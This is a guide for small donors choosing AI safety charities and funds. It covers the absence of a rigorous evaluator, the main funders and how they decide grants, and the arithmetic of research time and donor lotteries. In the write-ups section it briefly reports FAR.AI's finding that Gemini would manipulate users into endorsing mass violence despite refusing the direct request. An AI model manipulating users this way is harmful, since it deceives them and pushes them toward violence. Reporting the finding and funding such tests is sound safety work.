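# Choosing where to donate for AI safety without a rigorous charity evaluator

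## Why AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell

AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research on AI systems, policy work, public advocacy and training people to enter the field. Nonprofits and independent researchers do a good deal of it, and they depend on donations. Donors have to choose among well over a hundred organisations, many of them young, and much of the work is hard for an outsider to judge.

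In global health, donors deciding where to give can turn to a charity evaluator, an organisation that investigates charities and publishes recommendations with the reasoning and evidence behind them. The best known is GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. As of December 2026, nobody does this for AI safety. Individual donors rely on a mix of funds, articles, online platforms, acquaintances and their own guesswork.

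### What GiveWell does

GiveWell's *How We Work* lists four criteria for a charity: evidence that its programme works, cost-effectiveness, room for more funding, and transparency. One grant is enough to see how they fit together. In 2023 GiveWell approved $6.4 million for Malaria Consortium, a charity that gives young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the months when malaria spreads most. GiveWell (2024) worked out what $3,000 of that money does in Nigeria:

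1. Delivering one monthly course costs about $1.37, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses.
2. A child needs 4.4 courses a season on average, so the money covers 498 children under five.
3. Without the medicine, malaria would kill about 4.1 children a year in this group and among the older children around them, who benefit because the disease spreads less.
4. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, fall in the high season.
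5. The medicine prevents 46% of the 2.9, or 1.3 deaths.
6. Other funders react to the gift by moving some of their own money elsewhere. After a deduction for this, the $3,000 saves 1.0 life.

Step six corrects for funging, which happens when one donor's gift causes another funder to give less to the same project. The whole calculation produces a cost-effectiveness estimate, an explicit figure for the good done per dollar. GiveWell has typically estimated that its top charities save a life for every $3,000 to $5,500 donated, so a donor with $20,000 could expect to save about four to seven lives.

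The estimate is based on trials. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) draws on a meta-analysis in which the medicine cut malaria cases by 75%. (The 46% in step five is an average over a group that includes older children who take no medicine.) Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the room for more funding in Malaria Consortium's programme, meaning the amount it could use effectively on top of what it expects to receive, at $100 million to $200 million a year. GiveWell (2026) has already directed more than $500 million to this kind of medicine, so the programme can use another $20,000.

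Even so, the numbers involve a lot of judgement. GiveWell's malaria report has a section on how its conclusions could be wrong. A large study of real campaigns found that cases fell by only 25% to 55%. GiveWell thinks there is a 10% to 65% chance that somebody else would have paid, depending on the location. Its staff also admit that they have rarely gone back to check their predictions. GiveWell does not claim to be objective, but aims to be transparent so that readers can see each judgement call and disagree with it. This takes more than 70,000 research hours a year, according to Giving What We Can's *We should’ve done it in 1955*.

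### Where the method breaks down

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, have asked for something similar at least twice. In July 2023, one user asked *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* ("Longtermist" projects aim to improve the long-run future, mostly by reducing the risk of human extinction, and AI safety is a large part of them.) In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public figures of the form "$10 million to this organisation cuts extinction risk by 0.01% to 0.1%", but nobody could name an organisation that produces them.

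The main difficulty is that nobody can test the outcome. Researchers can compare children who took a medicine with children who did not, but an AI safety donor cares about whether a catastrophe happens, and there is no second world to compare with ours. One participant in the 2023 thread wrote that a trial would require running two Earths for a thousand years. Another wrote that longtermist work has no concrete feedback loops, meaning no interim results that show whether it is succeeding. A biosecurity worker on a project to detect pandemics early thought this claim too strong, because people can test intermediate steps, such as how well a method identifies known pathogens in genetic data. Someone replied that such tests leave the link between those steps and a lower risk of catastrophe as much a guess as before. That seems right, though the tests still allow a donor to compare projects within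 one narrow subfield.

Someone could multiply guesses together anyway. Michael Dickens, who takes commissions for this sort of modelling, told Trazzi that the modeller would have to make up numbers for highly uncertain inputs. He said that readers would disagree widely about those numbers and that changing them would radically change the answer.

One participant in the 2023 thread gave an example that supports Dickens. They imagined a campaign for a law on training the most powerful AI models, gave it a 4% chance of passing, and guessed that the law would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by 1%. Multiplying the two gives 0.0004, or 400 "microdooms" (millionths of the probability of catastrophe). They then noted that a badly designed regulator could make the law raise the probability by 5% instead, which would turn the gain of 400 into a loss of 2,000. GiveWell's estimates are rough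 too, but the uncertainty in its analysis of Burkina Faso doesn't turn a gain into a loss. Moving the malaria death rate, one of the shakiest inputs, across GiveWell's middle range of uncertainty takes the result from 8 to 25 times the value of handing out cash, so the programme is still good at both ends.

AI safety also changes faster than studies finish. Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell and then on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), made this point to Trazzi. She said that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. When she said this, ChatGPT was not yet three years old. A line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election.

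Someone in the 2023 thread generalised this, arguing that evaluators work well when charities have a track record, their programmes are stable enough for a review to hold for a few years, the field changes slowly, and the best organisations have funding gaps that nobody else would fill. Malaria medicine meets all four conditions. The same person guessed that at least the top fifth of longtermist organisations would be funded anyway, so a list of the best ones would be of little use to a small donor. That guess dates from 2023, but donors do lack information about the value of a marginal donation, which is what their money adds to the funding a project would have anyway. In AI safety, that depends heavily on what a few large funders decide in private.

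Austin Chen, the founder of the funding platform Manifund, gave Trazzi more social reasons. The field is tight-knit, and impressions of people and projects spread by word of mouth. Few people have the skill to do GiveWell-style analysis, and those who do would need thick skin to publish criticism of colleagues. The big funders gain little by publishing their judgements, since their own donors will support them either way, and each one they publish could cause them trouble. A representative of Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, partly confirmed this in the same thread. Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but it offers its advice to people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, so small donors don't see this analysis.

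No one has had a strong reason to build an evaluator, either. Zabel thought that probably far fewer small and mid-sized donors would respond to an evaluator's estimates than in global health. In the 2023 thread, a person who had taken early steps towards an evaluator said the obstacle had been lack of interest from funders, although a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund offered there to consider an application. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed AI safety charities every year until 2021, described the work as somewhat painful and never knew how many people it helped.

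Evaluators will never have a second Earth to use as a comparison, but secrecy, low demand for evaluations and the shortage of analysts all depend on incentives, which can change.

### Rough numbers and stated worldviews

Dickens explained why the estimates would be bad, but also said that people underrate them and should put more work into quantifying their beliefs. The inventor of the 400 microdooms figure agreed, calling it terrible but still better than nothing because writing it down shows what the answer depends on. The inventor also thought that ten hours of work on such an estimate could narrow the uncertainty a good deal. A critic in the 2023 thread replied that the error bars were irreducibly huge, so a final number would mislead donors who know little about the field. The critic wanted charities to publish their own back-of-the-envelope estimates instead, so that donors could see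 what each one assumes.

The critic's objection is a reason not to publish a ranking, but it isn't a reason to avoid the calculations, and the critic favoured grantmakers doing quick ones for themselves. Few people have published any, though Nuño Sempere built some models in 2021 and Chen later co-wrote an analysis of AI safety YouTubers.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Trazzi that an evaluator could get around part of the disagreement by stating a worldview and then estimating what an extra million dollars would do if that worldview were correct. Take a hypothetical charity that pays for doctorates in AI safety. A donor who expects AI to surpass human experts within three years should value it at close to nothing, because the students would graduate too late, but a donor who expects this to take twenty years might rank it first. An evaluator could serve both donors by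 scoring the charity separately under each view, since a single score that averaged the two would suit neither.

Nanda's format would also address a worry raised in 2023 that donors would anchor on the evaluator's worldview. But it requires donors to know what they believe about AI, and many do not. The estimates within each worldview would still not be backed by trials.

### Who funds the field, and the money on its way

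As of November 2026, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 13 institutional funders, though its figures are often best guesses. Coefficient Giving, funded mostly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave about $409 million in 2025 and expects to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. The next largest are the OpenAI Foundation (about $250 million expected in 2026), Longview ($200 million), Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation ($100 million each), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($64 million, from Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn). Lightcone Commons, a new grant process, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years an obvious choice for small donors, announced its closure in August. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give about $4 million.

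With so few large funders, Zabel's doubt about demand was reasonable in 2025, but it is less so now. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 after pricing them at $83. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), about half its staff take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. The article also cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the workforce at 5,300. That implies roughly 2,600 donors, pledging an average of nearly $9 million each before the match, though the amounts surely vary widely.

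It is unknown how much of this will reach AI safety. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that some Anthropic employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported AI safety, but charities for global health and animal welfare are courting the same people. The company's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though they can revoke those pledges.

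Most of the money cannot move yet, because agreements with the banks stop shareholders from selling for a time:

- On the first day of trading, staff, former staff and non-founder directors could sell up to about 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the filing capped such sales at 10% of the group's restricted holdings.
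- Further blocks come free on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and a much larger one after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. MarketWatch gives no split between employees and outside investors for these.
- For most holders the restrictions end by mid-May 2027 at the latest. The founders' can run until November 2027.

Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring. Some will then put the shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that take the gift immediately and pay it out to charities whenever the donor chooses.

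*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds. Partly because of such expectations, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It could do so quickly because GiveWell had already done the research. An Anthropic employee who wants to give to AI safety next spring has no comparable list of recommendations.

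### Where a donor can still get advice

The invented donor with $20,000 is worse placed than the Anthropic employee. Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Manifund reports that Longview's private funds are open to people giving over $100,000. These sources remain:

- Funds, which pool many donors' money for managers to grant out, and regrantors, people who have a budget of other people's money to grant at their own discretion.
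- Recommendation posts, public articles in which an individual says which AI safety organisations deserve donations.
- Public platforms and rankings, where projects describe their plans and ask for money. Manifund is one, and grantmaking.ai, a newer one, hopes to recruit analysts.
- Acquaintances in the field, who may know a project's staff and be willing to vouch for them.
- The choices of other funders, including their refusals, so far as a donor can find out about them.
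- The donor's own rough estimate of what the money would achieve.

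## Deciding how much research to do and whether to delegate the choice

The invented donor with $20,000 could choose a recipient in ten minutes or spend months on it. Research is worth doing while the donor expects it to improve the gift by more than the time costs. In hours:

break-even hours = gift × expected improvement ÷ value of an hour

Suppose that research makes a gift 10% more effective and that the donor values an hour at $50. A $20,000 gift that does 10% more good is as useful as a $22,000 gift, so the research is worth $2,000, or 40 hours. Other gifts and other assumed improvements give these results:

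| Expected improvement | $1,000 gift | $20,000 gift | $1 million gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 minutes | 4 hours | 200 hours |
| 10% | 2 hours | 40 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 200 hours | 10,000 hours |

The $50 is what the donor could have earned in that hour and given away. Someone who would otherwise have watched television can justify spending more hours on research, and someone who already works in AI safety research can probably justify fewer.

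These figures are upper limits, because the first hours of research usually achieve the most. If, to use invented numbers again, the first seven hours achieve half of the possible 10% improvement, the next seven achieve half of what remains, and so on, the $20,000 donor should stop after about 14 hours, when another hour would add less than $50. The research would then have made the gift worth $1,500 more and taken $700 of time. Continuing to 40 hours would take time worth about as much as the whole gain. On the same assumptions, a person with $1 million should do about 53 hours, and a person with $1,000 shouldn't start, since the first hour would add only about $9.

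There is little evidence for any of these percentages. Jeff Kaufman used to work mainly in order to donate, and he had enough to give that long research made sense on paper. In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, Kaufman (2022) recalls that he did little research, that it didn't change his views, and that he probably gave to the same places he would have chosen with far less money. Longview Philanthropy (2025) thinks that giving through a fund can be "massively more effective" than picking organisations oneself, but it gives no figure and has an interest in the question because it runs funds of its own. A donor with no particular reason to expect 10% from their own research might do better to assume 1% and stop after an afternoon.

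The research also has to lead to a better choice than the best option that takes almost no time, which is usually a fund. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025), in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*, would be surprised if a randomly chosen member of the effective altruism community could beat a professional fund manager after 40 hours of work, but finds it much more plausible after about 500. At $50 an hour, 500 hours cost $25,000, which is more than the invented donor has available to give.

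### Funds and regrantors

EA Funds, which runs the new Transformative AI Fund, argues that its managers hear about small projects that have no publicity yet and learn from seeing thousands of applications. It says individuals mostly find organisations with communications staff, which tend to need more money least. Longview Philanthropy adds that few individuals know how much cash an organisation has, how fast it spends it or who else is about to give. A fund can also end what Longview calls the waiting game, in which several donors want a project to go ahead but each holds back in case another pays.

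In *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, notes that about 4% of venture capital investments return more than ten times the money, and he uses that share as a rough guide to how often a risky grant succeeds hugely. At that rate, someone who makes five such grants has an 82% chance of no big success, while a fund that makes a hundred will probably have a few. This matters to a donor who would lose heart after five failures, but much less to one who only wants the highest expected value, because $20,000 is a tiny part of what the field spends and other people's grants already spread the risk. When a commenter asked why donors shouldn't just back the best bet, Lewars replied that he would recommend a spread of promising bets instead.

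Finding a fund to delegate to has become harder. In November 2025 Longview advised most people to give through funds, but two of the popular funds it listed, the Long-Term Future Fund and its own Emerging Challenges Fund, are now closing. The *Emerging Challenges Fund* had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors, less than $2,000 each on average, and Longview is closing it to concentrate on major donors. Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund had been passing its donations to these two funds. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for assessment, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund this December may therefore go partly to nuclear policy, and the rest will wait until Giving What We Can finishes more assessments in early 2027.

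The Transformative AI Fund and Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund both take gifts of any size. Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risk, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026). Giving What We Can lists both funds but hasn't assessed either.

A regrantor suits a donor who trusts one person's judgement more than a committee's, or whose view of AI is closer to that person's. Manifund runs a regranting programme for AI safety and aims to move money in about a week. The drawback is that nobody else has to agree that a grant is a good idea.

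### Advisers and their minimum sums

An adviser does much of the research but leaves the decision to the donor. Kaufman (2024), in *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?*, knew of nobody who did this for people giving $20,000 to $100,000 a year and asked whether anyone did. The replies turned up a few partial options, and cost helps explain why there weren't more. A former adviser to a family foundation guessed that one person working full-time could serve 10 to 20 donors of this size. Coefficient Giving advertises a salary of $295,000 for a *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*, a San Francisco post working with donors on global catastrophic risks. Split among 20 clients, that salary is nearly $15,000 each, which is about three quarters of a $20,000 gift but only 6% of a $250,000 gift. Cheaper advisers exist, but their pay would still equal a larger share of a small gift than of a large one. Another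 commenter thought that SoGive, which had tried to serve mid-sized donors, changed course because too few of them were interested or willing to pay.

These are the main advisers for AI safety in late 2026:

- **Longview Philanthropy.** People who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety get an introductory call, its top recommendations and access to a private fund. The full service, with tailored teaching and reports on how grants turned out, is for donors giving over $1 million a year. Reports on the private funds go to donors and not to the public.
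- **Coefficient Giving.** Its advice is free. Its chief executive told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) that there is no firm minimum but that it concentrates on major donors. The $250,000 figure comes from its website, as Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Its catastrophic-risk team works closely with more than two dozen donors. For everyone else there is a yearly list of staff suggestions. The list from Coefficient Giving (2025) had one entry for AI, the research organisation METR, and a note that entries were reasonably strong options and not necessarily the best.
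- **Effective Institutions Project.** It invites people planning "major donations" to get in touch but states no minimum on the page for *The Foundation Layer Fund*, its AI fund, which also takes public donations. It has published the strategy behind the fund. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom jenn quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum, passed on its report that it advises several major donors but had not reviewed that work.
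- **Rethink Priorities.** This research organisation is piloting personal advice for individual donors. One commenter in Kaufman's thread had spoken to its staff and recommended contacting them, but the pilot is for people who haven't settled on a cause.

Coefficient Giving can advise for free because Tuna and Moskovitz fund most of its work. It has recommended $400,000 over two years for the Effective Institutions Project, partly for advising donors, according to its grant page *Effective Institutions Project AI Governance Work*. Two of these advisers therefore depend at least partly on the same money, which is relevant to how independent their advice is.

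The $20,000 donor falls below the first two thresholds but has some cheaper options. In Kaufman's thread, a former grantmaker offered to send AI policy recommendations to anyone who asked. Another commenter suggested that three to ten donors could jointly hire a researcher for a month. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $8,000, or 4% of the total if ten donors had $20,000 each to donate. The researcher would have to improve their donations by a little over 4% to cover the cost.

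### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery achieves something similar without hiring anyone. Carl Shulman described the idea in 2016, and he and Paul Christiano ran the first one early the next year, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Donor lotteries*. With ten people like the invented donor, it works like this:

1. Each person pays $20,000 into a pot, which makes $200,000. A charity holds the money.
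2. A random draw picks one of the ten, so each has a 10% chance.
3. The winner researches where the $200,000 should go and tells the charity. The other nine have nothing more to do.

Each person still directs an expected $20,000 (10% of $200,000), but the amount of research changes. Under the invented assumptions above, ten separate donors would each do 14 hours of research and gain $800 after subtracting the value of their time. A lottery winner would do about 37 hours, because each hour improves a gift ten times as large. Averaged over the ten, the net gain is about $1,800 each, and the group does 37 hours of research instead of 140.

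This assumes that the winner can use $200,000 about as effectively per dollar as $20,000. Neel Nanda thought that was roughly true of his own giving. He was mainly attracted by the time saved, since with a 10% chance of winning he would do the work only one time in ten. He saw extra research after a win as a bonus.

AnonymousEAForumAccount objects that a donor lottery picks people by luck, while a fund picks its managers for their skill. Nanda answers that a winner can still give the whole pot to a fund, but AnonymousEAForumAccount worries that winners will overrate their own ability and has seen no evidence that any of them defer. Commenters on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* had suggested that giving the pot to a fund might feel like wasting the win. A defender replied that people can enter anonymously and that winners get help from experienced grantmakers, which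 addresses the social pressure but not overconfidence.

In the same discussion, a critic noted that past winners had each chosen only one to four recipients, and that the losers all stop looking, including people who might have found something unusual. The defender preferred a few deep investigations to many shallow and similar ones, but agreed that anyone with an unusual idea should fund it directly. Another weakness is the lack of recent public write-ups. AnonymousEAForumAccount says the last one by a winner came from the 2018–2019 lottery. Larks replied that more research still leads to better grants, even if nobody else reads it.

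Kaufman accepted the arithmetic but never entered a lottery, mainly because it is hard to explain. A friend who asks where to donate hears about a gamble instead of a recommendation, and may conclude that the donor threw the money away. He later added that the organiser has to approve the winner's choice, which can rule out grants to individuals, investments in companies and anything that might cause bad publicity. Many small AI safety projects consist of one person, so excluding grants to individuals could rule out much of what the winner wanted to fund.

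The case for a lottery holds for a donor who doesn't mind the awkward conversation and would give to a fund if the research turned up nothing better, but they may have trouble finding one. Giving What We Can usually runs its *Donor Lottery* in December. The pot drawn in January 2023 was $2 million, but the next one was $100,000, and Giving What We Can (2023) was looking for people to guarantee larger pots. It launched another lottery in 2024. A donor who plans to enter this December should first check that there is one.

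### Choosing directly

Some donors have advantages that general research can't give them. Longview's examples include having a nationality or political leaning that a grantee needs in its supporters, holding strong views that differ from those of existing funds, wanting to support election campaigns (which nonprofit funds can't advise on), and knowing of a project that others will miss. For instance, a donor might know someone who could test an idea with $30,000. Kaufman adds that US law limits how much one person can give a candidate, so a billionaire has less of an advantage there, and that some advocacy groups look better with many small supporters than with one very rich one. EA Funds concedes that well-connected donors can sometimes beat its recommendations.

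A donor with such a lead needs far fewer hours than one who surveys the whole field, because they only need to decide whether that project is a better use of their money than a fund. Without a lead, the 40 hours in the table are hard to justify.

### Guides that match effort to gift size

The *Donation guide* on AISafety.com, a website that lists resources for the field, sorts its advice by gift size and by how much time the donor has. The guide, last updated in June 2025, says people with $1 to $1,000 and less than an hour should use a fund or a lottery. With 1 to 50 hours, they can also back a specific project or let someone they trust choose. People who make AI safety a continuing commitment should read up on the problem, join the community and fund the work they think best, with a fund as a fallback.

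AISafety.com bases this on how many hours a donor has, rather than how many the gift justifies. At $50 an hour, 50 hours are worth $2,500, which is more than the largest gift in that bracket. It reasons that such donors give their thinking as well as their money, and may find projects that big funders miss. That can be true if they share their findings with other donors or plan to give for many years, but it isn't a good reason to spend a week on a single $1,000 gift.

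Longview's advice is closer to the break-even rule. Longview tells most people to choose one to three funds, make that decision once a year and look again when new reports come out. Lewars suggests large donors put about 70% into well-evidenced giving, 20% to 30% into funds that take risks, and at most 10% into risky projects directly. For the $20,000 donor, the last share would be at most $2,000. But the 70% share depends on charities with the kind of evidence GiveWell looks for, so someone who gives only to AI safety can't follow the split without changing it.

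## Judging a fund or regrantor before giving through it

A donor with $20,000 who wants someone else to choose the grants will mostly be choosing between the Transformative AI Fund, Founders Pledge's fund and a regrantor on Manifund. Far more is public about how grants are chosen at the larger options, but those have closed or are meant for bigger gifts.

| Route | Who decides | Outside donations, December 2026 |
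|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Managers, by average score | Closed in August |
| Transformative AI Fund | A new full-time team | Any size |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders, through the S-process | None |
| Lightcone Commons | Funders and the evaluators they pick, through the S-process | From people likely to give $50,000 or more in a round |
| Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund | Longview's staff | Closed, with last grants due in late 2026 |
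| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | Longview's staff | Over $100,000 |
| Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Founders Pledge's staff | Any size |
| Manifund's regrantors | One person each | Yes |

### Scores and staff judgement

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager led the review of each application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund paid if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold was once between 2.0 and 2.5, but the managers later raised it to 2.9. A hypothetical project scored +4, +3 and +1 would average 2.7, enough for funding before the increase but not after. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or roughly $42,000 on average.

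The LTFF's managers stepped down together this August. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), by one of them, says the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", so a new team shouldn't inherit the name. The writer also admits that grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics created legal risk for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that this risk came to limit which applications the writer would consider. Donors who chose the fund for its unusual bets probably couldn't see this limit. The old managers are directing up to three quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest is a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund.

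Lowe Lundin, who heads EA Funds' new *Transformative AI Fund*, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. The fund says its typical grants are $10,000 to $150,000. Its launch post describes the team and the projects it wants but gives no scoring rule. The fund promises a first quarterly report before the end of the year and asks donors to judge it by its reports. Donors who give before reading one are relying on Lundin's record in earlier jobs.

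According to Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, Longview's staff draw up a long list of candidates from their network and narrow it down. For each serious candidate, they fill in a template covering the theory of change (the stated steps from a project's activities to its intended result), what would happen without the grant, the possible harms and the views of outside advisers. They then rank the candidates roughly, rather than scoring applications, and fund from the top. Longview told Townsend that it makes few enough grants to compare them directly, and that maintaining a formal threshold would take time away from finding and checking grants.

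Founders Pledge explains its grants but says little about how it chose them over others. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) covers five grants worth about $1.16 million. Its community of donors gave $200,000 of this, and the fund gave the rest.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, uses the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders, who evaluate the applications. It works like this:

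1. For each applicant, a recommender draws a marginal value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do. The curve falls as the applicant gets more money.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to settle how much money to entrust to each.
4. Software gives the recommenders turns. At each turn, a small sum goes to whichever applicant stands highest on that recommender's curves, counting what others have already given.
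5. The funder looks at the result and can adjust the final sums.

Suppose a funder entrusts $60,000 each to two invented recommenders, Ana and Ben. A testing lab and a policy group, also invented, have applied. The table shows how much good Ana and Ben think each successive $20,000 would do, on an arbitrary scale:

| | First $20,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the lab | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
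| Ana on the policy group | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the lab | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben on the policy group | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Ana goes first and gives $20,000 to the lab. Ben thought the lab's first $20,000 was the best use of money too, but Ana has now covered it. The lab's second $20,000 is worth 5 to him and the policy group's first is worth 6, so he funds the policy group. The same thing happens in the next two rounds, and each project ends up with $60,000. (The real software uses much smaller steps, so it hardly matters who goes first.)

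Averaging the two sets of numbers would have given the lab $80,000 and the policy group $40,000. Turn-taking favours projects that one person loves and others don't, which helps unusual ideas. It also means nobody can stop a grant they think is harmful. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now adds a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves. This recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025.

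The curves can also favor applicants who ask for more. In 2021, the software assumed by default that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the applicant could use. If the first dollar is worth 10 and the maximum is $100,000, the dollar after $50,000 is worth 5. If the applicant makes a credible case that it could use $400,000, that same dollar is worth 8.75.

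*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender in this year's round, says that some colleagues drew curves that didn't match their opinions. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed some of them after the writer objected. The writer doubts having read any application in full, because the applications were so long and the software was clumsy. The writer still guessed that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

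The organisers replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. Even spending all of the suggested 30 hours on those 50 would allow just 36 minutes each. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the round's main track alone had a planned budget of $10 million to $20 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, has sometimes spent several times the suggested 30 hours. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he agrees with the specific criticisms but still views the process positively overall.

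Lightcone Commons is a new version that tries to fix some of these problems. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, says its evaluators can skip applications outside their field and that rounds will run every three months. Funders who like the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. If two funders have equal budgets and the first would give up to $100,000 and the second up to $150,000, each pays half of the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. Fees add 5% to the grants, including 2% for the evaluators. An evaluator who attracts $5 million earns $100,000, which is a reason to do the work well but also to recommend spending the money now.

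Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about 10 hours choosing one, or about 50 hours if they want to pick projects themselves. Someone who won a $200,000 donor lottery could take part, if the charity holding the money agreed.

### How regranting works

A Manifund regrantor gets a budget, finds a project and explains the choice on a public page. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and then pay it. In 2025 the whole platform, which also handles other kinds of donation, distributed about $6 million in 234 grants, an average of roughly $26,000. Because the grants are public, a donor can read about everything a regrantor has funded before adding to that person's budget.

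The S-process funders use a related system for urgent cases, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls speculation grants. Its organisers say individuals approved more than $8 million of these grants in April and May this year. On Lightcone Commons, if a grantor pays a project $10,000 and evaluators in the next round recommend money for that project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors whose choices the evaluators support can therefore keep making grants, while the others run out of money.

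Speculation grants from these individuals had already paid out about $6.7 million when the panel made its 2025 recommendations. Of that, $0.59 million, or 9%, exceeded what the panel recommended for the same organisations. The Secure AI Project, for instance, had been awarded $520,000, and the panel recommended $383,000. This rough comparison suggests that quick decisions by one person don't often overshoot what a slower group would choose. But the panel knew about the earlier grants, and the individuals and the panel could have made the same mistakes.

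### What the write-ups contain

Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to the Integrity Team at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and published a paragraph explaining why. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for manipulation tests for the EU's AI Office, which was about to gain powers to enforce rules on the most advanced models. A reader can see how the grant is meant to work and check next year whether the AI Office uses the tests. Founders Pledge's paragraph leaves out why the project might fail, whether someone else would have paid for it, and why it needed $500,000.

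The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entry for FAR.AI lists a recommendation of $919,000 for "General support". It gives no reasons, but it has some figures that Founders Pledge's paragraph lacks. The three groups of recommenders put in $63,000, $10,000 and $170,000, and the simulated average recommender put in $676,000. Of the total, $719,000 was a matching pledge, which FAR.AI would receive only if other people donated too. This is useful for a small donor to know, because their gift might bring in more of Tallinn's money. The fund also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a separate list for other donors with recommendations beyond what Tallinn paid for.

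Public reports often leave out a fund's doubts about a grant, even when the fund has written them down. Townsend found that Longview's internal notes nearly always included a case against the grant, but the public reports for its Emerging Challenges Fund left this out. The Long-Term Future Fund published less about each grant, but Townsend thought what it published was more even-handed. Longview's private Frontier AI Fund gives the public little more than totals, such as $11.1 million paid to 18 organisations in the first nine months, and offers the full report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000.

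Rejections are even harder to find. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list has 88 entries from a round of about 120 proposals and doesn't name the rest. That protects applicants from embarrassment, but it stops donors from seeing what the fund passed over. Reports rarely mention delays either. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports a five-month wait between the application deadline and the decision, which a donor couldn't learn from a list of grants. The Transformative AI Fund has promised to publish figures on its response times.

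### Giving What We Can's evaluation of Longview

Townsend's report, written for Giving What We Can in November 2023, is the most detailed outside check on a fund of this kind. Townsend assessed whether to recommend Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which then made grants on AI, biological and nuclear risks. Six of 16 fundraising organisations had said that a positive review would make them consider relying on Longview, so the verdict could also affect where other people donated.

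Longview showed Townsend its internal process documents, its questionnaires for grantees and an annotated list of its advisers. It also shared some private information on every grant the fund had made. Townsend saw nearly the full case for several of these grants, and only what Longview had told donors for the rest. He also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six grants or investigations from Longview's wider work. Longview had removed sensitive details from some documents. Only one of the cases he saw was a project Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded. The evaluation took about 10 researcher-days, including planning and correspondence.

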